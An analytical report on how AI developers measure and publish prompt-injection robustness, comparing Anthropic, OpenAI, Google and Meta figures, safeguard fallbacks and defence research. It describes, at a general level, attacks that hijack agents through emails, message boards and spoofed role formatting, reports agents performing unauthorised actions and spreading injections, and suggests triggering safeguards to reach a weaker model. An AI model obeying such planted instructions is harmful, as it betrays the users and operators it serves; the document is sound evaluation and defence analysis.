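The July card includes IPI scores for models from Anthropic's competitors. The table gives the chance that at least one attack succeeds against each model within 15 attempts.

| Model | Chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
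| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Publishing these scores is useful because buyers otherwise have little basis for comparing vendors. It is also advertising, since Anthropic picked this benchmark for its card and the result favours Anthropic.

According to the card, the Claude models ran without additional safeguards, while the others ran on their public interfaces, which may include some. If they do, the comparison favours the competitors, and the gap between the models without safeguards is wider than the results show. Anthropic also excludes Gemini 3.1 Pro from direct comparison because it was one of the models that participants had attacked in the competition.

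A more serious problem is that the benchmark's ranking doesn't hold in other tests. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 have nearly the same score in the table. In the browser test without safeguards and with reasoning on, at least one attack succeeded in 81 of the 129 scenarios for Opus 4.8, but only 9 for Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 has the worst score of the four Claude models on the benchmark and the best in the browser. The tenfold gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on stored attacks is good evidence about those attacks, but little evidence of how the two would compare if an attacker worked on each model separately. Anthropic didn't run any competitor's model through Shade or the browser test in either card.

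The scores also went out of date quickly. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) repeated the 2.0% figure for Opus 5 in July. Less than six weeks later, Anthropic reported 4.8% for Opus 5 on an enlarged benchmark with 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, scored 9.2%, and most of the other competitors scored between 24% and 53%. Opus 5 had gone from more than eight times as robust as its nearest outside competitor to about twice as robust, although the set of competitors had also changed. Fable 5.1 restored the wide lead with a score of 1.0%.

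For the September version, Anthropic left out every model that competition participants had attacked, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse than the others. This is fairer than the July approach of including such a model with a warning. The comparison is still uneven in one respect, because Gray Swan did not test Qwen 3.8 on desktop tasks. Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable on those tasks, with a 4.1% chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0% in other tool use. If Qwen is also more vulnerable on desktop tasks, its overall score makes it look more robust than it is.

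The two cards also differ on who selected the attacks and evaluated the Claude models. In July Anthropic wrote that "we" did both, but in September it credited Gray Swan. Readers should know which account is right because the table ranks Anthropic against its competitors.

### When a safeguard lets the attack in

Nearly every figure in the September card now describes a mixture of models rather than Fable 5.1 by itself. When Fable 5.1's cybersecurity or biology classifiers block a request, an older model answers instead, and Anthropic now requires outside testers to keep these classifiers on. As Anthropic says, this is closer to what users get.

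The fallback had the largest effect in the coding test, where it used Opus 4.8, which had the known weakness. Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests to Fable 5.1 that received a valid response. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests Opus 4.8 answered and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A safeguard against misuse had routed requests to a model that was easier to hijack. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

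The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded with reasoning on and without injection probes or auto mode. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. The coding column uses the older version of Shade.

| Model | Card | Coding | Desktop | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | July | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Mythos 5 | July | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
| Opus 5 | July | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
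| Sonnet 5 | July | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
| Fable 5 | September | 9.70% | 2.50% | 6.04% |
| Opus 5 | September | 2.68% | 0.18% | 2.09% |
| Sonnet 5 | September | 0.3% | 2.25% | 0.28% |
| Fable 5.1 | September | 9.26% | 0.07% | 2.64% |

Sonnet 5 works as a control for the coding test because none of its requests went to another model, and its rate is essentially the same in both cards. The rate for Opus 5 rose almost fivefold, and Opus 4.8 answered 57% of Opus 5's requests in September. For Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the rate rose from 0.45% to 9.70%, and Opus 4.8 answered 99% of requests. A reader comparing the cards without knowing about the fallback would conclude that Anthropic's models had become much easier to hijack in coding.

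In the browser test, the rate fell instead, from 29.7% of attempts for Mythos 5 in July to 6.04% for Fable 5 in September. Fallback can't explain the drop, because handing requests to Opus 4.8 should have raised the rate. But the test had changed by September, with 110 environments instead of 129 and attacks that came from testing against an older model, Opus 4.7. Anthropic had called the test adaptive in July, but in September it dropped that word and said where the attacks came from. The changes to the test could also explain the lower rates for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, so none of the three declines is evidence that a model improved.

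Fallback to Opus 4.8 still raised the attack success rate in the browser. Opus 4.8 took over in 11% of the attempts against Fable 5.1, and those attempts accounted for 20 of the 29 successful attacks. Roughly one in six attempts succeeded after a fallback, compared with about one in 115 without one. With auto mode on, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1, and one succeeded against Fable 5, again after Opus 4.8 had taken over. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and says all of them were in low-severity scenarios.

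On the IPI benchmark, by contrast, fallback made no visible difference. Attacks succeeded once in 1,653 runs when a fallback model answered, and four times in 5,471 when Fable 5.1 did. Most of the coding fallbacks went to Opus 4.8, so that model resisted almost every stored attack, yet Shade could hijack it on nearly a tenth of requests. This is among the clearest evidence in the cards that a good score on a static test offers little reassurance.

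### The stronger attacker and a labelling error

Gray Swan's stronger version of Shade produced the worst coding figures Anthropic has published. Without probes, 56.87% of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, and at least one succeeded in 38 of 40 scenarios. All of the successes came through the fallback model, Opus 4.8, which answered about 64% of requests, so attacks worked on nearly nine in ten of the requests it handled. None worked on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 handled itself.

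That explanation does not apply to Opus 5, because some of the successful attacks were on Opus 5 itself. The overall attack success rate was 90.93%. Sonnet 5 was again the most robust, at 19.47% with reasoning on.

Probes lowered the share of successful attempts to 12.80% for Fable 5.1 and 18.21% for Opus 5, but made hardly any difference at the scenario level. An attacker with 200 attempts still succeeded at least once in 36 of 40 scenarios against Fable 5.1, and in all 40 against Opus 5. Anthropic considers this attacker to have far greater advantages than a real one, partly because it trains on the test scenarios, and the absolute rates need to be read with that in mind. The same caveat applies to the older attacker that produced the 0.56% rate for Opus 5 in July.

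Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these results and for adopting the stronger attacker as its main coding test, but it gave the results little prominence. The executive summary of the September card describes Fable 5.1 as the company's most robust model on the IPI benchmark and leaves out the coding rates.

The card also corrects an error in how Gray Swan labelled some earlier runs of Claude 5 models. The runs were marked "without thinking", but the models were free to reason because the API's default setting had changed. The correction matters most for Opus 5 on the desktop. Without reasoning, attacks succeeded in 3.57% of attempts, not the 0.39% reported in July, and in four of 14 scenarios instead of one. In July the model had seemed equally safe with or without reasoning. On the corrected figures, a customer who turns reasoning off to save money or time takes on considerably more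 risk.

### The newest models

Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September. In the summary of its card, Anthropic says the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test, but warns that it is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions. The launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), makes a stronger claim, describing the model simply as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. Customers are more likely to read the announcement than the card.

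*Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported an improvement in October for Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model that Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive work.

The November release of Fable 5.2 should have reduced the fallback problem by passing fewer conversations to a weaker model. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic recorded about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks in early use than with Fable 5.1. But Opus 4.8 still answers when a cybersecurity block occurs, so an attacker who can trigger one deliberately, say by planting text that looks like hacking, might be able to direct the attack at the weaker model. Anthropic's figures don't show whether anyone has tried this.

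### What a customer can't find in the cards

Anthropic labels no results for companies that build agents on its API without the protections in its own products. The closest results are in the columns without probes or auto mode. In September, those runs included the fallback from Anthropic's products, and the browser runs took place inside Claude Cowork, which has its own instructions and tools. A company with a different setup could get better or worse results. The press coverage of Opus 5 was particularly misleading for such companies. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* led with an attack success rate of zero across 129 scenarios, which depended on auto mode. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 11 of those scenarios with reasoning on and in 15 with it off.

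The coding tables include results with the probes but not with auto mode, which is now the default in Claude Code. Auto mode adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, so the attack success rate for a default installation is probably lower than the 12.80% of attempts reported under the stronger attacker, but how much lower is unknown.

The July and September cards also don't report, alongside the injection attack success rates, how often the probes or auto mode block legitimate work. An attack success rate of zero is hard to interpret without that figure and the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes under the same settings.

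The tables also do not break successes down by scenario or by the harm involved. Anthropic states that the successful browser attacks on Fable 5.1 were of low severity, but readers cannot judge this without a list of the ten scenarios and the attacker's goal in each. The cards note that the highlighting of best scores ignores the margin of error, but the injection tables have no error bars. Buyers therefore have to work out for themselves which differences are meaningful, with only 14 scenarios in the desktop tests.

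## What OpenAI, Google, Meta and other developers publish

Anthropic publishes the share of attacks that succeed, while OpenAI usually publishes the share that fail, so higher is better on OpenAI's scale. Subtracting either figure from 100% gives the other, but the choice of scale strongly affects how big a change looks.

### OpenAI's tests with known attacks

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) contains one prompt injection test. It covers connectors, which link a model to outside services such as a mailbox, and uses attacks OpenAI already knew about. GPT-5.5 scored 0.963 out of 1, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The share of attacks that succeeded therefore rose about eighteenfold, from 0.2% to 3.7%.

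The scores are rounded to three decimals, so GPT-5.5's true failure rate could be anywhere from about 15 to 25 times that of GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI doesn't give the number of attacks, but a score of 0.998 requires at least 400 if each attack counts as a pass or a fail. With 400 attacks, GPT-5.4 Thinking would have failed once and GPT-5.5 about 15 times. That difference is too large to be due to chance, provided the attacks were reasonably independent.

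In the same table, the score rose from 0.649 for GPT-5.1 Thinking to 0.971 for GPT-5.2 Thinking, a change nine times as large as the later drop. But the failure rate fell only twelvefold, from 35.1% to 2.9%.

By July the drop had disappeared. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI repeats the connector scores of the three older models but gives GPT-5.5 a score of 1.000, which means that fewer than 0.05% of attacks succeeded. OpenAI says in a general note that the card's comparison scores come from recent versions of each model and may differ slightly from earlier cards. But GPT-5.5's failure rate fell more than seventyfold, and OpenAI doesn't comment on the change in the injection section. Customers can't tell whether OpenAI fixed a real weakness after April or the April measurement was faulty.

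The July card also includes results for stronger attacks of the same type, which OpenAI aimed at web search and function-calling (how a model operates its tools). The table shows both tests, with the published scores converted into the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Connectors: score | Connectors: attacks that succeeded | Search and function-calling: score | Search and function-calling: attacks that succeeded |
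|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.649 | 35.1% | 0.423 | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.971 | 2.9% | 0.568 | 43.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.998 | 0.2% | 0.697 | 30.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.000 | under 0.05% | none given | none given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.000 | under 0.05% | 0.910 | 9.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.000 | under 0.05% | 0.946 | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.999 | 0.1% | 0.897 | 10.3% |

GPT-5.4 Thinking resisted nearly every connector attack, but almost a third of stronger attacks succeeded against it. GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of its family, had a perfect connector score, but one attack in 11 succeeded in another test. A buyer who saw only the connector scores would learn very little about these models.

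Some cards report scores only for connectors. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), dated 6 August, covers new versions of Sol and Luna for ChatGPT, while the July versions stayed in the coding agent Codex and in ChatGPT Work. Sol again scores 1.000 on connectors. OpenAI writes that Luna performs on par with previous models, but the table has no column for Luna and no row for the search and function-calling attacks mentioned in the text.

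### GPT-Red, the in-house attacker

On 3 August OpenAI added a much tougher test to the July card. The attacker was GPT-Red, an in-house model OpenAI had disclosed a few weeks earlier. In training, OpenAI rewards GPT-Red for finding text that makes a defending model break a higher-priority instruction.

OpenAI reports direct and indirect injection attacks separately. In direct injection, the user tries to override the instructions that the vendor or developer has given the model. In indirect injection, the attack arrives through a tool, as in the inbox example. According to TechRepublic, direct attacks against Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time, compared with 3.77% for indirect attacks. The indirect rates for the cheaper models were slightly lower, at 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna.

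A company whose agent reads email mainly needs the figure for indirect attacks, while one that lets strangers talk to its agent needs the figure for direct attacks too, because its users may be the attackers. OpenAI had such an agent running a vending machine in one of its offices. According to TechRepublic, GPT-Red got the agent to cut its prices, cancel someone else's order and offer goods worth over $100 for 50 cents.

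OpenAI calculates these rates by dividing successful attacks by all queries to the defending model, so they can be low even when the attacker usually succeeds eventually. For example, if GPT-Red stopped each time it succeeded and needed about 27 queries on average, the rate would be close to the published 3.77% even if it had succeeded in every scenario. OpenAI doesn't give the share of scenarios in which GPT-Red eventually succeeded alongside this rate.

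The three models also rank differently on each test. Luna was the most robust against GPT-Red and Sol the least. In the results Anthropic reported in July for Gray Swan's benchmark of stored attacks, the order was reversed, and attacks succeeded against Luna more than twice as often as against Sol. Terra ranked first on the search and function-calling attacks. A customer deciding whether the cheaper models are safe enough would therefore reach a different answer depending on the test. OpenAI had trained the GPT-5.6 models on GPT-Red's attacks, which may have made all three similarly robust on that test but not against other kinds of attack.

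### GPT-6 Astra against two attackers

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports the GPT-Red tests again, but as the share of attacks that the model resisted. Robustness to indirect injection rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra. Attack success therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, another eighteenfold change. Robustness to direct injection reached 99.99%, so the failure rate fell from 0.05% for Sol to 0.01%. That is about a fivefold improvement, though rounding makes the factor very uncertain.

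OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red's attacks and then used GPT-Red to test it. The training is a good way to fix weaknesses that GPT-Red can find, but the test is a poor guide to how Astra handles other kinds of attack. OpenAI addressed this in its jailbreak tests by taking half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training. It describes no such precaution for the injection tests.

It did, however, commission an outside check from Gray Swan. On 1,810 stored attacks covering coding, tool use and desktop tasks, the estimated chance of success within 15 attempts was 27.0% for Sol and 8.5% for Astra. The improvement is real but much smaller than the one OpenAI measured itself. Part of the difference comes from the units, since one rate is per attempt and the other allows 15. Applying the formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ to the GPT-Red rates, as if every attempt had the same independent chance,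 makes them roughly comparable:

| Model | Expected within 15 attempts, from GPT-Red's rate | Measured within 15 attempts, Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3% | 8.5% |

The formula overstates the chance when scenarios differ in difficulty, and the two tests use different scenarios. Even so, GPT-Red looks like the harder test for Sol and the easier one for Astra, which would make sense if training had made Astra especially good at resisting GPT-Red.

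The Gray Swan comparison may also favour Astra a little. OpenAI describes the version of Astra that Gray Swan tested as "safeguards-enabled" and doesn't say whether Sol was also tested with safeguards enabled.

The jailbreak results show how much the choice of attacks can exaggerate an improvement. Astra refused 97.3% of a fixed set of high-risk biology prompts, while Sol refused 5.8%. On cybersecurity prompts, Astra refused 91.5% and Sol 59.0%. OpenAI warns that attackers had designed these prompts to break its earlier models, so Sol was bound to do badly. It gives 95% confidence intervals for the jailbreak scores but not for the injection rates in the text.

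### An injection test under another heading

Another test in the Astra card closely resembles indirect injection, although OpenAI puts it in the alignment section. The agent gets a browsing task but has no internet connection, and the user hasn't asked it to talk to anyone. The browser's stored files contain a message board that it can find, with posts that encourage it to disclose private information, to promise favours or to approve illicit access.

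In samples where the model found the board, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to communicate with the apparent agents there in 84% and carried out the unauthorised action in 52%. Astra tried to communicate in 27% and never carried out the action. The smaller GPT-6 Sol did so in 11%.

OpenAI repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the 52% figure does not estimate how often it happens in normal use. But a reader who saw only the injection section would find a 3.77% failure rate for the same model. The posts appear to come from other agents, and a model may trust those more than an email from an unknown sender. If so, the danger will grow as companies run more agents together.

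In simulated tool environments, OpenAI's testers found injections that made an agent pursue the attacker's goal and also copy the attack into its own emails, files and Slack posts, according to a report by the security company Adversa AI cited in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). A success rate counts such an attack once, however many other agents it infects.

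### GPT-6 Sol, Luna and the November models

OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol and Luna to the Astra card on 22 September. It describes both as substantially more resistant to injection than their predecessors, but shows the indirect injection results in a chart, with no figures in the text. For these results, Cross cites a blog's analysis that gives 97.13% robustness for Sol and 95.80% for Luna.

These figures don't fit OpenAI's description very well. They imply a modest improvement for Sol, with 2.87% of attacks succeeding against GPT-6 Sol compared with 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol. For Luna, they imply that the attack success rate rose from 2.94% to 4.20%. The blog may have misread the chart, or OpenAI may have changed the test, and OpenAI published no text that settles the question. Cross also dates the results to 7 October, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, the index page for its safety documents,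 lists a separate October update for the two models. The figures are too uncertain to show that Luna got worse.

The smaller models, Sol and Luna, appear far weaker than the flagship, Astra, which let through 0.21% of attacks. A company that chooses Sol or Luna to save money shouldn't rely on Astra's results.

The GPT-6.2 card followed in November. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were worse in early tests than GPT-6 Astra at resisting attempts to get round their rules. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying it saw regressions in jailbreak resistance and adjusted the models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. Because the attacker in a jailbreak is the user, the regression is weak evidence about hijacking, where the instruction might be planted in an email. Making the models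 refuse more user requests wouldn't necessarily stop such an instruction.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that average attack success fell from 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. The attackers in this test were trying to extract the model's hidden reasoning, which a competitor could use to train a copy, so these rates don't measure how often an agent can be hijacked. OpenAI tested the older model with its original safeguards and the newer one with updated safeguards, so the model itself may account for only part of the drop.

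### No successes against dots

OpenAI's most detailed product test covers dots, the always-on agents it launched on 29 September. Each dot runs on GPT-6 Astra, has its own cloud computer and browser, and handles recurring work across email, text messages and Slack. Dots read new messages without a user watching, which makes them an obvious target for adversarial inputs.

OpenAI tested dots against an internal version of GPT-Red in two ways. In the bulk test, each of 100 runs sent a dot 500 simulated emails, 166 of which were attacks. None of the 16,600 attack emails succeeded. In the iterative test, GPT-Red kept rewriting a single email based on the dot's responses and tool calls. None of its 2,638 attempts, made across 100 chains, succeeded. The attacker had unusually good information, including the rules on when a dot must ask the user for confirmation.

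The large numbers make the results look more precise than they are. Emails in the same run shared an inbox, and attempts in the same chain were versions of the same attack, so they weren't independent. Counting runs or chains instead gives n = 100 and an upper limit of about 3% at 95% confidence. For the bulk test, this means at least one of the 166 attack emails could still succeed in about 3 in 100 such inboxes. Treating all 16,600 emails as independent would put the limit at 0.02%.

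OpenAI gives no result for another model or for a dot without the confirmation rules, so readers cannot tell how much the zeros reflect a strong defence and how much a weak attacker. Each run also included 334 harmless emails, but OpenAI does not report how often a dot held up legitimate work. For the separate model that reviews risky actions, OpenAI measured both how often it rejected disallowed actions in edited records of work and how many of 5,000 real employee requests it refused.

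In early testing, human testers found problems with sensitive disclosures and with asking for confirmation, though all their attempts to send data from an OpenAI address to a Gmail address failed. OpenAI changed the rules and retested some scenarios. It then launched dots while still working on "known vulnerabilities". Its reasons were that the attacks typically needed a lot of preparation and either very permissive instructions from the user or advanced techniques, and were often hard to reproduce.

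It doesn't report how many attacks were tried or how many worked. The first of those conditions also offers limited reassurance, since people may well give an always-on agent permissive instructions so that it stops interrupting them.

### Google and Meta

VentureBeat found no prompt injection rate in Google's documents when it compared the four developers. The Gemini 3 model card listed prompt injection under mitigations, and the launch material described the model as more resistant but gave no figure. Google's separate safety framework report covered red-teaming but not prompt injection.

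The Google DeepMind report by Kurakin and colleagues gives attack success rates for Gemini 4 Argon, including the 34% of scenarios in which an attack succeeded within 320 attempts. The test was harder than OpenAI's in some respects, because the attacker was as capable as the defender and needed to succeed only once in hundreds of attempts. But the team switched off the protections outside the model, so the figures don't show how well a Google product resists attacks.

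Meta's results are limited to LlamaFirewall, a set of safeguards that developers can put around a model. VentureBeat reports a test on AgentDojo, a public benchmark with 97 tasks, in which attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time without a defence. The rate fell to 1.75% with both a classifier called PromptGuard 2 and an auditor called AlignmentCheck running.

The tenfold reduction is evidence that the safeguards work on this benchmark. But the 17.6% rate is for the undefended agent in the test, and a company that puts LlamaFirewall around a different agent will start from a different rate. The reduction may not carry over either, as Anthropic's probes worked much better in coding than on the desktop. Because AgentDojo is public, developers can tune a filter to it, and an attacker who knows the filter can design attacks that evade it. Buyers would also need to know what share of ordinary tasks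 the agent still completes with the safeguards on.

Meta's newer model, Muse Spark, did slightly better than GPT-5.6 Sol in Anthropic's July comparison. This result concerns a model, but a competitor chose the benchmark and published the score.

### The four companies compared

In June, VentureBeat concluded that no two of the four disclosures matched. They differed in the number of surfaces, and VentureBeat found a live injection bounty only at Anthropic. It also credited Anthropic with openly reporting that its coding results had worsened, whereas OpenAI had published GPT-5.5's lower score without calling it a regression.

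The last column of this updated comparison shows the chance that at least one of Gray Swan's stored attacks succeeds within 15 attempts, which is the closest available measure to a common scale.

| Developer | June comparison | Later results | Gray Swan benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tool use, coding, desktop and browser, with an adaptive attacker | Stronger coding attacker; scores for competitors' models | 1.0% (Fable 5.1) |
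| OpenAI | Connectors only, with known attacks | GPT-Red tests; coding, tool use and desktop through Gray Swan; email tests of dots | 8.5% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Google | No rate found | Adaptive attacks on Gemini 4 without outside safeguards | 9.2% (Gemini 3.7 Flash, published by Anthropic) |
| Meta | Safeguards tested on AgentDojo | Muse Spark score, published by Anthropic | 16.5% (Muse Spark) |

Small differences in the last column mean little because the models ran on different versions of the benchmark and with different safeguards. Anthropic's September version was almost the same size as OpenAI's, but the Muse Spark score comes from the smaller July version, which seems to have been easier. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 20.0% on the July version and 27.0% on OpenAI's, and Opus 5's rate also rose between Anthropic's two versions. Muse Spark might therefore do worse on the current attacks.

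The gap between 1.0% and 8.5% is probably too large for these differences to explain, but it applies only to stored attacks. Fable 5.1's coding results against the stronger version of Shade show that a low score on this benchmark can be very misleading.

OpenAI's reporting has come much closer to Anthropic's since June, although Anthropic still gives separate results for more surfaces. OpenAI averages the GPT-Red rate over all its test environments, so customers can't work out the rate for browsing alone.

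The comparison doesn't cover Microsoft, Amazon, xAI or the Chinese developers, so their absence from the table doesn't mean they publish nothing. The only Chinese model with a result here is Qwen 3.8, and that result comes from Anthropic's September card.

### Reasons for withholding detail

The safeguards section for dots is a public summary of an internal report. OpenAI says it left some material out because the full version includes "information potentially useful to attackers".

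This is a sound reason to withhold the text of working attacks. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 often worked on the other models too. A developer that published its successful attacks would therefore help people attack its competitors' customers as well as its own. The same reason applies to flaws in dots that OpenAI hasn't yet fixed.

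The argument is much weaker for success rates. An attacker who learns that 3.77% of attempts succeed still has to find one that does. TechRepublic reports that OpenAI even named one of GPT-Red's techniques, Fake Chain-of-Thought, and disclosed that it had worked more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI can publish that safely, it can presumably publish how many human attacks on dots succeeded.

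Detailed rates can sometimes help an attacker choose a target. Anthropic disclosed in its September card that its classifiers hand some requests to Opus 4.8, which is easier to hijack. Attackers can use that information, but customers also learn of a risk they couldn't have discovered from the headline score. If a flaw is serious and quick to fix, a developer could reasonably withhold the details until it is fixed. Withholding them indefinitely leaves customers exposed to anyone who finds the flaw independently.

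Another difficulty is how quickly products change. OpenAI doesn't withhold results for this reason, but it cautions readers about comparing cards because its models, graders and datasets change between releases. The caution is fair, since its index of safety documents lists two updates to existing GPT-6 models for October alone. OpenAI's Astra card shows how to deal with the problem. It includes a dated change log, separate appendices for later products, and reruns of some tests on older models. OpenAI did not use the same method for GPT-5.5's connector score, which changed without explanation.

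OpenAI also drops tests that recent models have nearly perfected. The Astra card omits the connector test and the search and function-calling test for this reason. Scores on the connector test were clearly near the maximum, but GPT-5.6 Sol still failed the search and function-calling test 9.0% of the time in July. OpenAI doesn't publish Astra's scores on that test, so readers can't check whether Astra has nearly perfected it.

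OpenAI kept its connector test after GPT-5.4 Thinking got a near-perfect score, and the next model, GPT-5.5, did worse. If OpenAI had dropped the test, nobody outside the company would have known about the decline.

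## Vendor reports on ordinary, non-hostile work

An agent that refused every request would score well on both hijacking and misuse tests, but it would be no use to customers. An attack success rate therefore needs to be accompanied by a measure of how well the agent does ordinary work.

Benign utility is the share of tasks an agent completes when nobody is attacking it. Utility under attack is the share of users' tasks it completes when the content it reads contains an injection. False blocks, where the model or a safeguard stops something legitimate, can lower both.

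An agent can fully handle misuse by refusing, because the request itself is harmful. Refusing isn't enough against hijacking. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the agent has to ignore the planted instruction and still use the email or web page around it. If it stops at the first suspicious sentence, the attacker fails, but the user's task doesn't get done.

Utility under attack can also mislead, because an agent can complete both the user's task and the attacker's in the same run. In one test by He and colleagues, an agent completed 37 of 40 user tasks (92.5%), while 12 of the 40 attacks succeeded. Both must have happened in at least nine runs, so the agent completed between 62.5% and 70% of the user tasks without also carrying out the attack. Buyers need to know this percentage, but it is rarely published.

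### False blocks in the vendors' documents

Anthropic publishes results for both malicious and permitted requests in its paired misuse test of Claude Code, which ran each request ten times. Opus 5 refused 89.00% of the malicious runs and helped with 99.82% of the permitted ones. That means it let through about 67 of 610 harmful runs and turned away about one legitimate run. The ten runs of each request are not independent, so the sample is effectively 61 requests of each kind.

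Anthropic's July and September cards have no such pairing for prompt injection, so the cost of auto mode in interrupted work remains unknown.

OpenAI also gives no task completion rate alongside GPT-6 Astra's 99.79% robustness to prompt injection, though it says its training preserves the ability to complete legitimate tasks. For user requests, by contrast, its system card plots how safely the model handles harmful requests against how often it refuses harmless ones, and OpenAI says Astra improves on earlier models in both.

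Some vendors report only a change in the number of blocks. According to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks overall than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Cybersecurity blocks fell by 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If those were the only two kinds, roughly three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity.

The 55% figure comes without a base rate. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi estimated that the safeguards on the original Fable 5 fired on something like 5% of ordinary queries. If the rate for Fable 5.1 was similar, Fable 5.2 would block a little over 2%, though this relies on a guess about an older version.

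The number of blocks could also have fallen because the safeguards let more dangerous requests through, rather than because they blocked fewer harmless ones. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but to check this, readers would need to know the share of harmful requests each version stopped.

### When more attacks make a weaker defence

OpenAI trains its models on attacks that GPT-Red finds. In November 2026, He and colleagues, from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology, tested the intuitive assumption that a larger collection of successful attacks should produce a stronger defence.

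Two published attack generators, RL-Hammer and PISmith, were run against two small open models on 560 practice tasks. On Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. On Llama-8B, the two generators produced similar numbers of working injections, 1,783 and 1,671.

The researchers then retrained each model on each collection in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to copy the actions it took when there was no attack. In reinforcement learning, it earns a reward for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. Finally, they took 40 tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark and tried three attacks that had not been used in training. The table shows how many tasks the most successful of the three hijacked.

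| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 (27.5%) | 19 of 40 (47.5%) |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 of 40 (15.0%) | 5 of 40 (12.5%) |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 (25.0%) | 11 of 40 (27.5%) |
| Llama-8B, supervised | 6 of 40 (15.0%) | 8 of 40 (20.0%) |

The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four cases. But in two of those three the difference is only one or two tasks, and even 19 against 11 could be chance with a sample of 40. The results are good evidence that a larger collection doesn't guarantee a better defence, but only weak evidence that it makes the defence worse.

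He and colleagues suspect that the generators repeat themselves. Once a generator finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it earns the same reward each time it reuses it. Both tools encourage variety but measure it by wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that RL-Hammer met the variety requirement by changing capital letters and adding irrelevant text.

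The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, measures variety in technique instead. A language model describes how each successful attack works, leaving out details such as account numbers. The system then reduces these descriptions to 32 basic techniques and scores each new attack from 0 to 1 by how fully the known techniques explain it. The attacker earns an extra reward:

extra reward = attack success (0 or 1) × (1 − share explained by known techniques)

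A reworded copy of an old attack adds almost nothing to the score. Models trained on PIPETTE's attacks had the lowest hijacking rates in all four comparisons, between 2.5% and 20.0%. PIPETTE's collections were also the largest, so size does no harm if the attacks are varied. The researchers don't claim to have proved that variety explains the whole difference, and they haven't checked the model that scores variety against human judgement.

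### Defences that stop the work

Of two trained versions of Llama-8B in the same experiments, the one with the lower worst-case hijacking rate also completed fewer ordinary tasks, somewhat like the agent that refuses everything. The rate was 15.0% after supervised training on RL-Hammer's attacks and 25.0% after reinforcement learning. The supervised version completed only 15.46% of ordinary tasks, compared with 29.90% for the reinforcement learning version and 40.21% for the original model.

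Safeguards around the model can have a similar drawback. The next table shows how Qwen3-4B did under ChatInject, an attack that imitates the hidden formatting used to mark who is speaking. Meta's PromptGuard classifier discards any content it flags. Sandwiching repeats the user's request after each piece of outside content. CaMeL has the agent write its plan from the user's request before it reads anything else. PIPETTE here means the complete system, which also trains the agent to check whether each planned action serves the user's request.

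| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed under attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.19% | 31.90% | 61.86% |
| Sandwiching | 17.38% | 47.38% | 60.82% |
| CaMeL | 0.95% | 33.81% | 57.73% |
| PromptGuard | 0.24% | 16.19% | 63.92% |
| PIPETTE | 1.43% | 58.10% | 64.95% |

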